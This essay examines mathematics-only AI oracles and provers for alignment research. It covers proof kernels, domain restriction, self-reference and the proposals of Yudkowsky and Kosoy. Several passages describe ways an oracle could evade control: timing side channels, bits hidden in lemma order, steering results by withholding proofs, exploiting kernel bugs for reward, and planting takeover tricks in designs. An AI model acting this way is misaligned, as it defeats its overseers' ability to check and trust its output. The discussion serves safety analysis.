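# Asking Mathematics-Only AI Systems to Solve Problems About Agents and Self-Reference

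## What a mathematics-only system is meant not to know

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them want. Researchers in *agent foundations*, a mathematical part of the field, look for definitions and theorems about what an agent is, how it ought to reason and decide, and when it has grounds to trust its own conclusions or those of a system it builds. AI systems have become good at proving theorems, and some alignment researchers want to use them for agent foundations.

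Using mathematics-only systems to work on agent foundations is in tension with an older safety idea. People who expect AI to become dangerous have hoped that a system confined to mathematics would be safer than a general one, partly because it would know little about people or itself. But the problems of agent foundations are about reasoners, and some describe a reasoner much like the system that would have to solve them. Whether this matters depends on what the formal problems refer to and what a solver must represent to solve them.

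### Statement in, proof out

A *mathematical oracle* is an AI system that only answers mathematical questions, usually by returning a proof or a verdict. The name comes from *Oracle AI*, the AI safety term for a system that only answers questions and so affects the world only through whoever asks them. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguished this general idea from a *domain-specific oracle*, a component that answers questions in one field, and wrote mainly about "math oracles". They modeled these on computer algebra systems, which compute integrals and rearrange equations, and urged researchers to combine such systems with theorem provers.

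The theorem prover has since moved to the centre of the idea. In the current form a person poses the question in a *proof assistant*, software in which people write both mathematical statements and their proofs as code. The proof assistant in the news is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

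```lean
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) :
    ∃ m, n < m :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The first two lines are the *formal statement*. They contain the theorem's name and the claim that for every natural number n there is a larger number m. The third line is the *proof*, which consists of a candidate for m, namely n + 1, and a fact from Lean's library that n is less than n + 1. If the candidate were n itself, the second part would have to show that n is less than n. The library fact does not show that, so Lean would reject the theorem.

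The *kernel* is the part of Lean that makes the final check on a proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's internals, defines it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or a neural network wrote the proof. The system that searches for proofs is the *prover*, today usually a neural network, and nobody has to trust its reasoning so long as a kernel checks what it produces.

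The kernel checks only whether a theorem's proof is valid. Lean's manual treats the meaning of the theorem's statement as a separate question. If the example had used ≤ instead of <, a prover could offer n itself as m, and the kernel would accept the proof even though the theorem no longer guaranteed a larger number. Only a person reading the statement can catch that error. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output, Lean's developers recommend a tool named comparator. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the prover's code inside a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the theorem matches the one in the file.

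Kernels are small, but people write them and they have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes to version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026). The other, fixed six days later in version 4.32.2 of Lean (2026), worked even against comparator. One defence is to write several independent kernels, because if two disagree, at least one has a bug. The developers of Lean (2026) list independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself beside the reference kernel in C++. This defence is good but not complete, because whoever found the second July bug showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in the Rust kernel nanoda.

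### Leaving people out

The kernel makes an oracle's answers checkable. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant, gives the fullest argument that the oracle should also be ignorant of people. Both are associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on agent foundations. A human model, in their sense, is anything in a system that captures how people think, choose or approve, such as a network that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. *Domain restriction* means limiting what a system learns, what people ask it and what it can output, so that it lacks such knowledge.

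Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that audits are less informative when an AI system models humans. Suppose a system designs the public transport of a new city, and engineers test it on invented city data and find that the designs look sound. If the system has no model of human judgement, this is decent evidence that the designs are sound, because the system had little means of aiming only to look sound. If it does have such a model, the designs will be fitted partly to the city and partly to the reviewers, and the reviewers cannot separate the two by relying on their own approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who learns the material before a test with one who learns past tests. The higher the second student scores, the less the score reveals about their grasp of the material. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, a human model raises the mutual information (the amount that one thing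 reveals about another) between the system's outputs and the process that audits them.

Removing human models does not remove the problem entirely. Engineers who reject a strange design, adjust the system and run it again are selecting for whatever gets past them. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, but they expect such repeated debugging to exert much weaker pressure than optimisation inside the system.

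The rest of their case concerns faulty systems, since a builder with a sound theory of safe AI may still implement it badly. A faulty system with a good psychological model of people can work out what mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how to hide its activity from them. The two authors also think that a design for modelling humans is close to a design for manipulating them. They prefer abstract objectives because, if a bug flips the sign of the objective, one about puzzles does less damage than one about human preferences. They add that detailed models of people might themselves be able to suffer and might contain agent-like parts, though they think the extra risk from such parts is small.

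Theorem proving suits this argument unusually well, and Kumar and Garrabrant name it as a task that is independent of humans. A kernel checks the proofs, and writing a valid proof requires no knowledge of psychology. However, a prover could still benefit from studying its checker. If training rewards whatever the kernel accepts, a strong enough prover could earn the reward by finding a flaw in the kernel, and an AI model has already helped a person find such a flaw.

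Another limit of restricting an AI system to mathematics is that this protects people only while the system stays separate from other AI systems. Sarma and Hay argued that flaws in a mathematical oracle carry little inherent risk while people use it only for mathematics, but that a larger AI system containing the oracle might exploit those flaws to mislead its user.

Kumar and Garrabrant raised the most serious objection themselves when they asked how solving theorem proving outright would produce a better future. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed the point in his Alignment Newsletter. He argued that people want very specific behaviour from AI systems, and that a system must take in a great deal of information about what they want in order to deliver it. A system that understands all that information has a human model, if only an implicit one. A system without any such model, he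 concluded, "will not be very useful, and people will use other techniques".

The objection applies slightly differently to a mathematical oracle. The user puts the entire request into a formal statement, so the prover does not need to work out what the user meant. (The statement still leaks some information, since a puzzle carries traces of whoever set it, as Kumar and Garrabrant note.) Instead, the user has to find problems that can be stated formally and whose solutions would help. Agent foundations is one possible source of such problems, which is much of its appeal here.

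Shah's prediction about other techniques has held up well so far. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within about a day. Alpöge found it with Claude, a general-purpose model not confined to mathematics.

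### Leaving the system itself out

A *self-model* is information inside a system about its own workings, behaviour or circumstances that it can use in reasoning. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes (2019) proposed building systems without one. He was thinking of a predictor that learns from the whole internet. Such a system could know a great deal about computers, AI projects and people without identifying any of them as itself.

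Byrnes's reasoning resembles the case against human models. He argued in reply to a commenter that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to steer events through its answers. It must represent its own acts, such as writing a 0 into a certain register, and their consequences, such as programmers reading the register and changing what they do. With both, it can learn how its decisions affect the world. Kumar and Garrabrant's restriction removes much of the knowledge of consequences, because an answer has its effects through the people who read it, while Byrnes's removes the knowledge that the answer is the system's own. Either gap is enough to prevent the system from learning how its decisions affect the world, so a designer who is unsure of achieving one has reason to want the other as well.

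The argument about audits also applies to self-models, although Kumar and Garrabrant did not extend it that far. Engineers who test a transport planner on invented cities assume it will behave the same way on a real one. A system that could recognise its own test runs could behave differently in them.

Byrnes offered his post as brainstorming, and commenters questioned its basic assumptions. One agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but saw no way to build one, since a system can predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world. Training for prediction may well produce a self-model, then, even if nobody wants one. Byrnes withdrew one of his three example systems in response. Another doubted that self-unawareness is enough for safety, and pointed to evolution, which has no model of itself yet fills the world with more material for evolution to work on.

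The first of these objections is weaker against a system that only does mathematics. A system that predicts internet text will encounter text about AI systems and benefits from understanding them, but that understanding doesn't help a prover working on prime numbers. It does help if the theorems are about provers, and mathematicians have been able to state such theorems for almost a century.

### How arithmetic refers to proofs

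Statements and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and a number can stand for any finite string. Kurt Gödel built his incompleteness theorems of 1931 on this fact, and the technique bears his name, *Gödel coding*. One version goes as follows. Give each symbol a number: 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for S (which means "the number after"), 3 for the equals sign. To code a sentence, take the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order, one for each symbol, and raise each prime to the number of the symbol in that position. The sentence 0 = 0 has three symbols, numbered 1, 3 and 1, so its code is

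2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270.

Factoring 270 recovers the exponents 1, 3, 1, and therefore the sentence they encode. The false sentence S0 = 0, meaning that one equals zero, has the code 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7¹ = 10,500.

A proof is a list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The same method codes the list, with the codes of the sentences as the exponents. In a system that has 0 = 0 as an axiom, the one-line proof of 0 = 0 has the code 2²⁷⁰, a number of 82 digits. To check whether a number p codes a proof of the sentence with code s, one factors p, reads off the lines and checks each against the axioms and rules. This procedure is mechanical, and Gödel showed that a formula of ordinary arithmetic, written Prf(p, s), can express its outcome.

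The *provability box* now takes one line to define. For any sentence φ, write ⌜φ⌝ for its code. Then

□φ means: there is a number p such that Prf(p, ⌜φ⌝).

□(0 = 0) is the claim that some number p satisfies Prf(p, 270), and it is true because 2²⁷⁰ does. The sentence ¬□(S0 = 0), where ¬ means "not", is true exactly when no number codes a proof that one equals zero, which means the proof system is consistent. Both are written as ordinary arithmetic statements about whole numbers.

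The box always refers to a particular proof system, so changing the axioms changes Prf and the meaning of □φ. □φ is the claim that a proof of φ exists in that system, which is different from φ itself, and Löb's theorem limits when the system can prove that □φ implies φ. An oracle that answers "provable" is reporting that □φ is true, and one proposal for a safe oracle would let it output only that single bit.

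With coding available, a sentence can refer to itself. Gödel did this with a description, because the code of a sentence is always larger than any number that appears in it, so a sentence cannot contain its own code written out. Let A(x) be the formula "if the number x is put in place of the variable in the formula with code x, the resulting sentence has no proof", and let *a* be the code of A(x). The sentence A(*a*) is about the result of putting *a* in place of the variable in the formula with code *a*. That formula is A(x), so the result is A(*a*) itself. A sentence or program that refers in this way to its own code, or to its own proof system, exhibits *formal self-reference*.

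### Four things a problem can be about

The problems people might give a mathematical oracle can be sorted into four levels by how close their subject is to the oracle itself.

1. No agents at all. The Riemann Hypothesis belongs here. Nothing in its statement reasons or chooses, and this stays true however large the proof grows. Alpöge's runs to 17 million lines. On the day of its release Sutherland (2026), in *RH Lean proof*, logged that all 175,187 of its modules compile, that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independent kernels accept the whole.

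2. Any agent that meets a definition. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. The theorem applies to people, firms and programs alike. Its proof treats an agent as an ordering of gambles and uses nothing else about it. A prover might happen to satisfy the conditions, but the theorem does not single it out.

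3. The proof system or program that the prover itself runs. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented a complete checker for Lean that he wrote in Lean. It runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the C++ original and can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. Because the checker is a Lean program, people can state and prove theorems in Lean about how a Lean kernel behaves, and Carneiro took some first steps. A prover that works on such a theorem hands its answer to a program of the very kind that the theorem describes.

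4. The prover's own present situation. Suppose an operator will stop a run in ten minutes, and the question is whether this run should finish its current line of search or start another. The answer depends on which run "this" is and on when "now" is. Arithmetic has no symbols for either word.

A problem about a prover's own program is easy to confuse with one about its present situation, because both are in some sense about the prover. Suppose two provers are given the source code of a Lean kernel, and one submits its work to that kernel while the other works in a different proof assistant. Both can try to prove that the program with this code never accepts a proof of S0 = 0, and if one succeeds, the other can follow the same argument. Neither has to know which program will check its work. To conclude "the program that is about to check my answer never accepts a proof of S0 = 0", a prover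 also needs the premise that the program about to check its answer is the one with this code. That premise concerns a particular computer at a particular moment, and no theorem about the code establishes it. *Self-location* is a system's recognition that a program or situation described to it is its own, here and now.

Byrnes made the same distinction with an example. A system running on a supercomputer in Mexico might read news about an AI project on that supercomputer, and even study the project's source code, without concluding that the project is "me". He maintained that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. This seems right as a point about logic, but it is less clear what follows for a trained system, which may have evidence about itself beyond the text it is given. The commenter who expected self-models to arise on their own would disagree with Byrnes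 about such systems.

A self-model can exist without formal self-reference or self-location. A prover that tracks which kinds of lemma it usually fails on, and allocates its effort accordingly, has a modest self-model even if it has never processed its own code and has no information about where it is running. Formal self-reference can also occur without a self-model. A program that prints every provable theorem of arithmetic will eventually print theorems about its own code, but it makes no use of them. Self-location would connect the two, because a system that recognises a program as itself can use theorems about that program to predict and plan its own behaviour.

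## A one-bit provability oracle and a proof assistant for alignment researchers

The shortest answer a mathematical oracle can give is one bit indicating whether it produced a valid proof. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this design through an imagined conversation. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds fault with one version after another until she reaches one that he thinks might be safe but tells her is useless. The Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) of the title is a standard list of axioms for mathematics.

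### From a question-answerer to a single bit

Alice begins with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on whether its builders can give it exactly that goal, which is difficult to define formally. Alice says that such an AI must at least be safer than one that acts in the world, or easier to build. Bob asks by how much, because the restriction also limits what the AI can achieve. He thinks an AI that could act, and build its own nanotechnology, could stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a time, and he calls a success of this size *pivotal*. A question-answering AI could match that only if someone asked it how to build an AI that acts, which would bring back the original danger. If the question-answering AI is only 0.01 per cent safer, Bob says, the gain does not justify the lower chance of a pivotal success.

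Alice tries physical isolation by putting the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for its answers. Bob doubts that people can foresee every strategy a much smarter mind could use, and he points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's transistors. Alice then runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, so that it cannot work out how its computations relate to the radio waves.

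The rest of the conversation is an unfinished sketch, and some of the reasoning needs filling in. Bob says that the AI can manipulate the human who reads its answers. Alice decides not to tell it about humans, which is also Kumar and Garrabrant's restriction. Bob answers that the AI may be able to deduce a great deal from its own code. He gives no examples, but a large program contains plenty of evidence about the people who wrote it, such as the limits they set and the names they chose. If he is right, Alice cannot keep an AI ignorant of people while letting it study itself. The same worry applies to a prover that receives another AI system's code as part of a theorem, since people wrote that code too.

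Alice now stops trying to control what the AI knows and limits its output to a few bits. Bob objects that an AI that can choose when to answer can convey information through the delay, and Alice says she would control the timing as well. When Bob asks what she could do with so few bits, she suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob asks how she could trust the answer. Alice thinks she could, because the AI cannot coordinate with future AIs, whereas humans are honourable and keep their word. Bob insists that it can and that there is proof of this, probably meaning theorems about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. The AI might then recommend whichever policy makes a hostile AI more likely.

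Although the answer about policies is only one bit, Bob objects that Alice can't check it and that a false answer takes the AI no more effort than a true one. In Alice's final version, the AI outputs ZF proofs of theorems that people fixed in advance. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the proof. Bob agrees that "this complete system might actually work".

A verdict of 1 establishes □φ for ZF, because it means that a valid proof exists, whatever the AI's motives were. A 0 means only that no valid proof reached the verifier. The AI may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it.

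This matters if people can ask many questions in a row. One reader, commenting on *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the explanatory website Arbital, compared the box to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. A person who gets only yes-or-no answers can still recover the full assignment by asking whether a solution starts with 1, then whether one starts with 0, and so on. The commenter added that this works if the AI always tries its best, but that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

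Suppose someone wants a three-bit string with a certain property, which only 110 and 011 have, and always tries 1 before 0. If the AI proves everything it can, the box returns 1 for "a string starting with 1 has the property", 1 for "a string starting with 11 has it", 0 for 111 and 1 for 110, so the person ends up with 110. If the AI withholds its first proof, the person moves on to strings starting with 0 and ends up with 011. The AI can therefore choose the result even though every statement for which the box returns 1 is true. The person could also ask for a proof that no string starting with 1 has the property. No sound system can prove this, so the person would see that neither claim had been proved, but would still not know whether the AI was unable or unwilling to find the missing proof.

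Alice's box avoids this because the theorems are fixed beforehand, whereas here each question depends on the previous answer. The answers to a few thousand such questions could spell out a complete computer program, one bit at a time.

### Why Bob calls the box useless

Alice's first suggestion for the box is to ask whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable in ZF. Bob asks how that would save the world. She says it would advance mathematics, and he replies that people say this when they want their favourite project to sound pivotal. Alice protests that the box might advance mathematics beyond what humans could do in two hundred years. Bob accepts that it would put certain fields decades ahead, but says his own, the mathematics done at MIRI, would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month".

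His reason is that most of the work is in thinking up the theorems, and the box can only tell you whether a finished statement is provable. By his account, his colleagues have almost never known exactly which theorem they wanted while remaining unsure whether it followed from ZF, "except for maybe 7 days at a time".

Yudkowsky has said that he would welcome a counterexample. In a September 2021 online conversation arranged by MIRI, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform some pivotal act, without having to explain the theorems to people, that plan would "trump everything else". He added that he would not know how to build even that AI safely. He then imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange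 for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. In that case, he said, people could try to build a shallow system that memorises many proof patterns through self-play and searches very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He was not sure this would work, and he saw no significant overlap between that task and "help us solve alignment".

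No aliens have made the offer, so somebody has to find the theorem. A commenter tried in the question session that closed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022). The proposal was a statement of the form

∃ f : (A → R) → A such that P(f).

Here A is a set of possible actions and R is a set of scores. The function f takes a rule that scores every action and returns one action, so f is an optimiser. P would be a safety property, for example that f, while running, never creates other optimisers that work against its aim. A proof would then provide a particular f and a guarantee that it is safe.

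One respondent replied that if P is only the statement "f picks the highest-scoring action", then such an f exists, namely argmax, but knowing this helps nobody. Most of the difficulty is in the scoring rule, which requires describing the world at a usable level of detail, working out what each action would lead to and judging how good the outcome is. By the time people could write "this system is aligned" as a formula, the respondent argued, they would probably know how to build an aligned system directly. This argument applies to the sentences people usually hope for. The respondent did not rule out a simpler sentence whose proof would be decisive, but said nobody seemed close to finding one.

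One possible form for such a sentence came up in a discussion of *why theorems a brief defence*. A participant would be comfortable switching on an AI that is safe if and only if the Goldbach conjecture is true (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Mathematicians are confident of the conjecture but have not proved it. Alice's box would be very useful here, since a single 1 would settle whether to press the button. But someone would first have to prove that the AI's safety is equivalent to the conjecture, and that theorem would have to mention the AI. Another comment in the discussion was that "Formulating the right theorem is likely more difficult than proving it."

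### Asking the oracle for a design

Alice also says that if most of the work is in thinking up theorems, the AI could suggest them. She asks whether it could "show you the form of a tiling agent", meaning an agent that can build successors that keep its goals and build further successors that do the same.

Bob becomes "very worried" that an AI that outlines a framework for building AI, and proves something about it, might smuggle in "some deadly trick of decision theory" that lets it take over. He lists three tricks that people at MIRI had already found. In *Pascal's mugging*, someone promises an agent an astronomically large payoff, and the agent complies although the promise is almost certainly false. In *probable environment hacking*, an AI is led to conclude that it is probably living in a simulation, so it tries to please whoever controls it. The third is blackmail. An agent design vulnerable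 to any of these could pass every test its builders thought of and still obey whoever knows how to exploit the weakness. Bob says that once the AI may choose which theorems to present, it has "a rich output channel" and many ways to influence the design of future AI.

We can measure a channel's richness by counting the answers that would satisfy the person asking. If there are n such answers, the AI can choose among them and so convey up to log₂ n bits of its own information.

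- A verdict on a fixed statement carries at most one bit, and the AI can shift it only by withholding a proof.
- A proof of a fixed statement leaves more room. Suppose the proof needs 20 lemmas that do not depend on one another. The AI can put them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, all equally valid, and its choice of order can carry 61 bits.
- A design leaves more room still. Suppose people ask for a program 1,000 bits long, which is only 125 characters, and their specification is strict enough to reject all but one program in a million. About 2⁹⁸⁰ programs remain, so the AI can settle 980 of the 1,000 bits as it likes.

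The count understates the difference between a proof and a design. The order of the lemmas affects nothing unless a person or a later AI reads a message in it, and people who distrust the prover can have the kernel check the proof and then discard it, much as Alice does. They have to keep a design, because they asked for it in order to build it, so every bit that the specification left open becomes part of a working system.

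The kernel also gives less protection. It can confirm that a design has a stated property, but it doesn't check properties that nobody stated. A bare definition gets even less scrutiny, because definitions are neither true nor false and the kernel accepts any that is well formed. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way to oversee AI, leaves humans to check that a statement means what people intended. That is harder if the AI also wrote the definitions, because people must first work out what those mean.

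It is easy to go from asking for a proof to asking for a design without noticing. The Lean theorem in the previous section states that a number larger than n exists, and its proof contains one, n + 1. The prover could have chosen n + 2 or n + 1,000,000. If we replace "a larger number" with "an agent that has property P", the request for a proof becomes a request for a design. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* relies on this substitution. It describes an oracle that takes a loosely worded problem, formalises it, proves it and explains the proof, and notes that people could also ask it to "find X such that X has property Y". Its twenty proposed uses include a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", an optimal AI chip and a program whose effects stay within limits of space and time.

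Commenters on the list mostly raised objections about formalising the questions. One wrote that a theorem prover normally receives a question that is already formal, so the imagined oracle does a different and harder job. Another noted that people had spent years trying to specify the diamond problem (stating formally that an AI should produce diamond) without success. The list's author conceded that only two or three of the twenty uses were practical with systems that people would build before AI progress outpaces them, and defended the list as a reply to the claim that provers "would not help at all". The list defines an aligned AI as one that simulated humans would approve of after unlimited time to study the world it made. One commenter objected that this definition could admit *siren worlds*, which score well on a test because they were optimised to pass it. The author thought such worlds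 were rare and arose only under intense optimisation. But a powerful search for an X that satisfies Y is intense optimisation, so the worry is hardest to dismiss in the case the list was written for.

Bob's fear requires an AI that wants to influence the future. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the thinking needed to answer a question can also be dangerous, whatever the form of the answer. In his view, trouble starts when a problem forces a powerful mind into domains where dangerous strategies are easy to find, and he put "write AI code for us" and modelling human psychology in detail among the worst. Ngo expected that an AI trained only to prove theorems could go far beyond human level without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people underestimate how much theorem proving shares with other thinking, since humans prove theorems with abilities they first used for chipping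 handaxes and dealing with one another. Neither had an experiment to settle the disagreement. On Yudkowsky's view, a proof about tiling agents is more hazardous than a proof about primes even if the AI returns only one bit for each, because the solver has to think about agents that preserve themselves.

### A proof assistant for a careful project

In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in Lean, had helped solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at silver-medal level. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, took this as evidence that work on AI proof assistants is a good way to reduce risk from AI. She argued that good enough assistants would speed up agent foundations enormously and might determine whether the field succeeds. She also liked that the plan uses growing AI capability for alignment in a relatively safe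 way, so that it helps more as AI becomes more dangerous.

She soon limited her claim to a hypothetical safety-conscious project that builds proof assistants for agent foundations, leaks no dangerous knowledge and does not put the technology to other uses. She was not saying that work on proof assistants at a company like DeepMind does more good than harm.

Kosoy asks for proofs and leaves the designs to people. A researcher writes the definition of an agent and the property it should have, and the assistant looks for a proof. In the terms of Bob's complaint, the assistant can hold back a proof, or hide a message in one, but it does not get to propose the agent. (Long formal proofs do often introduce definitions of their own, and a researcher who adopts one of them as a useful concept has accepted a small design from the prover.)

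Kosoy agrees with Bob that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalisations, but she calls proofs "a critical arc in the loop". A researcher drafts a definition, conjectures that it has some property, and tries to prove it. A failed attempt often shows that the definition is wrong, so the researcher revises it and tries again. Bob's estimate of a week or a month is probably too low, because it counts only the rare weeks in which a finished statement was waiting to be proved or disproved. It leaves out the drafts that researchers would have tested if a test took minutes, and the ones they never wrote down because testing was too much trouble. How much too low it is depends on how many drafts fail because they are disproved and how many because they turn out to be irrelevant, and nobody in the debate offered numbers. One commenter accepted Kosoy's argument only up to the point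 where proof search is plentiful and the bottlenecks lie entirely elsewhere.

Others doubted the value of the proofs themselves. One sceptic thought that agent foundations researchers care mostly about understanding why a result holds. He imagined an alien sending a gigabyte-long formal proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which may be good evidence that the hypothesis is true but would teach its readers little. He was also uneasy about letting language models do alignment research and report it as formal proofs, since people would be relying on systems they do not understand to determine what is safe. The alien example counts against using Kosoy's assistant to teach. In the loop, though, a researcher can still learn from a long proof, or even a bare verdict, that a draft survived.

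The other main objection was that such research would also advance general AI. One commenter expected techniques developed for proof assistants to improve the reasoning of general models and so bring dangerous AI sooner. He noted that DeepMind had tested a natural-language reasoning system built on its general model Gemini alongside AlphaProof. Kosoy thought the theorems themselves posed little risk, because discovering theorems is not the main driver of AI progress. She answered that a responsible group could keep its techniques secret, publish no code and sell access as a service, perhaps only to chosen people. She does not consider Google's parent company Alphabet to be such a group. The commenter replied that the work might need enormous computing power, which would tie it to large companies from which the ideas would spread.

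What the commenter feared has largely happened. General-purpose models now do research-level mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, reports that during 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about unit distances, and that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, largely on its own. A careful project starting today would therefore add little to general capability by catching up. It would also have less reason to exist, unless its members were willing to accept a weaker prover because it knows only mathematics.

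Another commenter suggested automating more of the researchers' work, including literature reviews and coming up with research ideas. Kosoy could see the case for automating literature reviews but doubted that automating research ideas would work. The suggestion also changes the hazard, because an assistant that proposes research ideas to people who design agents has the channel that Bob refused to give Alice's AI.

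### Searching for simple structures

A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, proposes asking for designs from the start. The plan relies on the Simple Alignment Solution Assumption, that problems such as *corrigibility* (building an AI that lets people correct it) have solutions as simple as expected utility maximisation or causal models. Such a solution would be a mathematical structure that theorems determine almost uniquely, and experts could recognise it within a few days of work even if they could never have invented it. If the assumption is true, people need a search engine for mathematical structures.

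The author proposes to train a model through self-play, without human-written text. A theorem counts as useful if provers, given it as an extra assumption, often use it when they try to prove or disprove random statements. Associativity, the rule that (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), should score well. The model would look for simple structures with many short, useful theorems, and people would add requirements and change them when the results disappoint. Because the model would never have seen human data, the author expects little risk that it manipulates the people making these changes.

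The scoring rule is flawed because a search that rewards useful theorems will favour contradictory structures above all others. The author's own example is "1 = 2", which would be incredibly useful because anyone who assumes it can prove every statement by contradiction. People can reject 1 = 2 at a glance, but a structure whose contradiction takes a thousand steps to derive would look extraordinarily rich until somebody derived it.

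*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes FERMAT, the closest existing system to this search. In FERMAT, a program builds a theory step by step. At each step it forms a new definition from old ones, states a conjecture or sends a conjecture to an automatic prover. For instance, it can add "for some z" to "x × z = y" to obtain "x divides y". A score for how interesting each new concept is guides the choices, and a language model evolves the small programs that compute the score. These learned scores led to notably better discovery in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written scores.

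Tsoukalas and colleagues counted a discovery as a success when it appeared on a list of well-known concepts. Agent foundations has no such list for the concepts its researchers most want, since nobody has defined them yet. A score that works for divisibility may not rate a good definition of corrigibility highly.

Gangloff offers indirect evidence on the usefulness criterion. He asked how well different measures predict which theorems mathematicians single out in Mathlib, for example by listing them as main results or giving them names. He took pairs of one singled-out theorem and one ordinary theorem from the same field, and counted how often a measure ranked the singled-out one higher. Guessing gets 50 per cent. Ranking theorems by how much later theorems use them got between 58 and 63 per cent, the worst of the measures he compared. Features visible as soon as a theorem is proved, such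 as the size of its proof and how much earlier work lies beneath it, together got 78 to 83 per cent, and adding later use did not improve the score. Use in a library is not the same as use in proofs of random statements, and what mathematicians admire may differ from what alignment needs. Still, if usefulness is a poor guide to the mathematics people value, those who run the search will have to supply most of the judgement through their added requirements. Gangloff also thinks models have not yet mastered the leap that produces new and meaningful premises.

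If the assumption of near-uniqueness held, it would help with Bob's worry. When only one structure meets the requirements, the AI can't slip in a trick by choosing among acceptable answers. People could check uniqueness by asking for a proof that any structure meeting the requirements is equivalent to the one they received. This turns part of the design request back into a request for a theorem, whose proof the kernel can check. People would still have to make sure that the requirements describe what they want, which again raises the difficulty of stating "aligned" as a formula.

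The author warns that a search for simple structures could return the code of a hostile AI, even when the answer is unique. The author's example is AIXI-tl, a reward-maximising agent with a short definition that considers every program up to a certain length and running time. It is far too slow to use, but if faster algorithms of similar simplicity exist, the search will probably find them. A correct answer of this kind would be dangerous even if the model had no intent to deceive, did not know that people exist and had no preference about what they build. The author proposes showing the results only to people who will not rush to implement the first code they see.

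## A 2026 list of alignment problems for mathematicians and AI provers

AI systems took sixteen months to get from school competition problems to the Riemann Hypothesis. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language. Former medallists, rather than the Olympiad, graded the proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the Olympiad officially certified.

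Research problems came next, starting with easy ones. A website collects the hundreds of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In January 2026, number 728 became the first that mathematicians recognised an AI system as having solved on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument. Aristotle, a prover made by Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof and simplified that proof in a second run. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to extract a human-readable version.

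Counts of such successes can be misleading. Number 397, which an AI system also solved that month, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese team selection test. In another project, an AI search through 700 Erdős conjectures labelled "open" produced 13 results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include old solutions that the search found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

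Other systems search for formal proofs directly. George Tsoukalas and colleagues described one in May 2026, separate from the FERMAT system. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), it keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still have gaps. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro revise a sketch in response to Lean's feedback and can call AlphaProof on a single gap. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes validation.

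The formal proofs also grew much longer. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines of Lean. The Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September wrote 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them.

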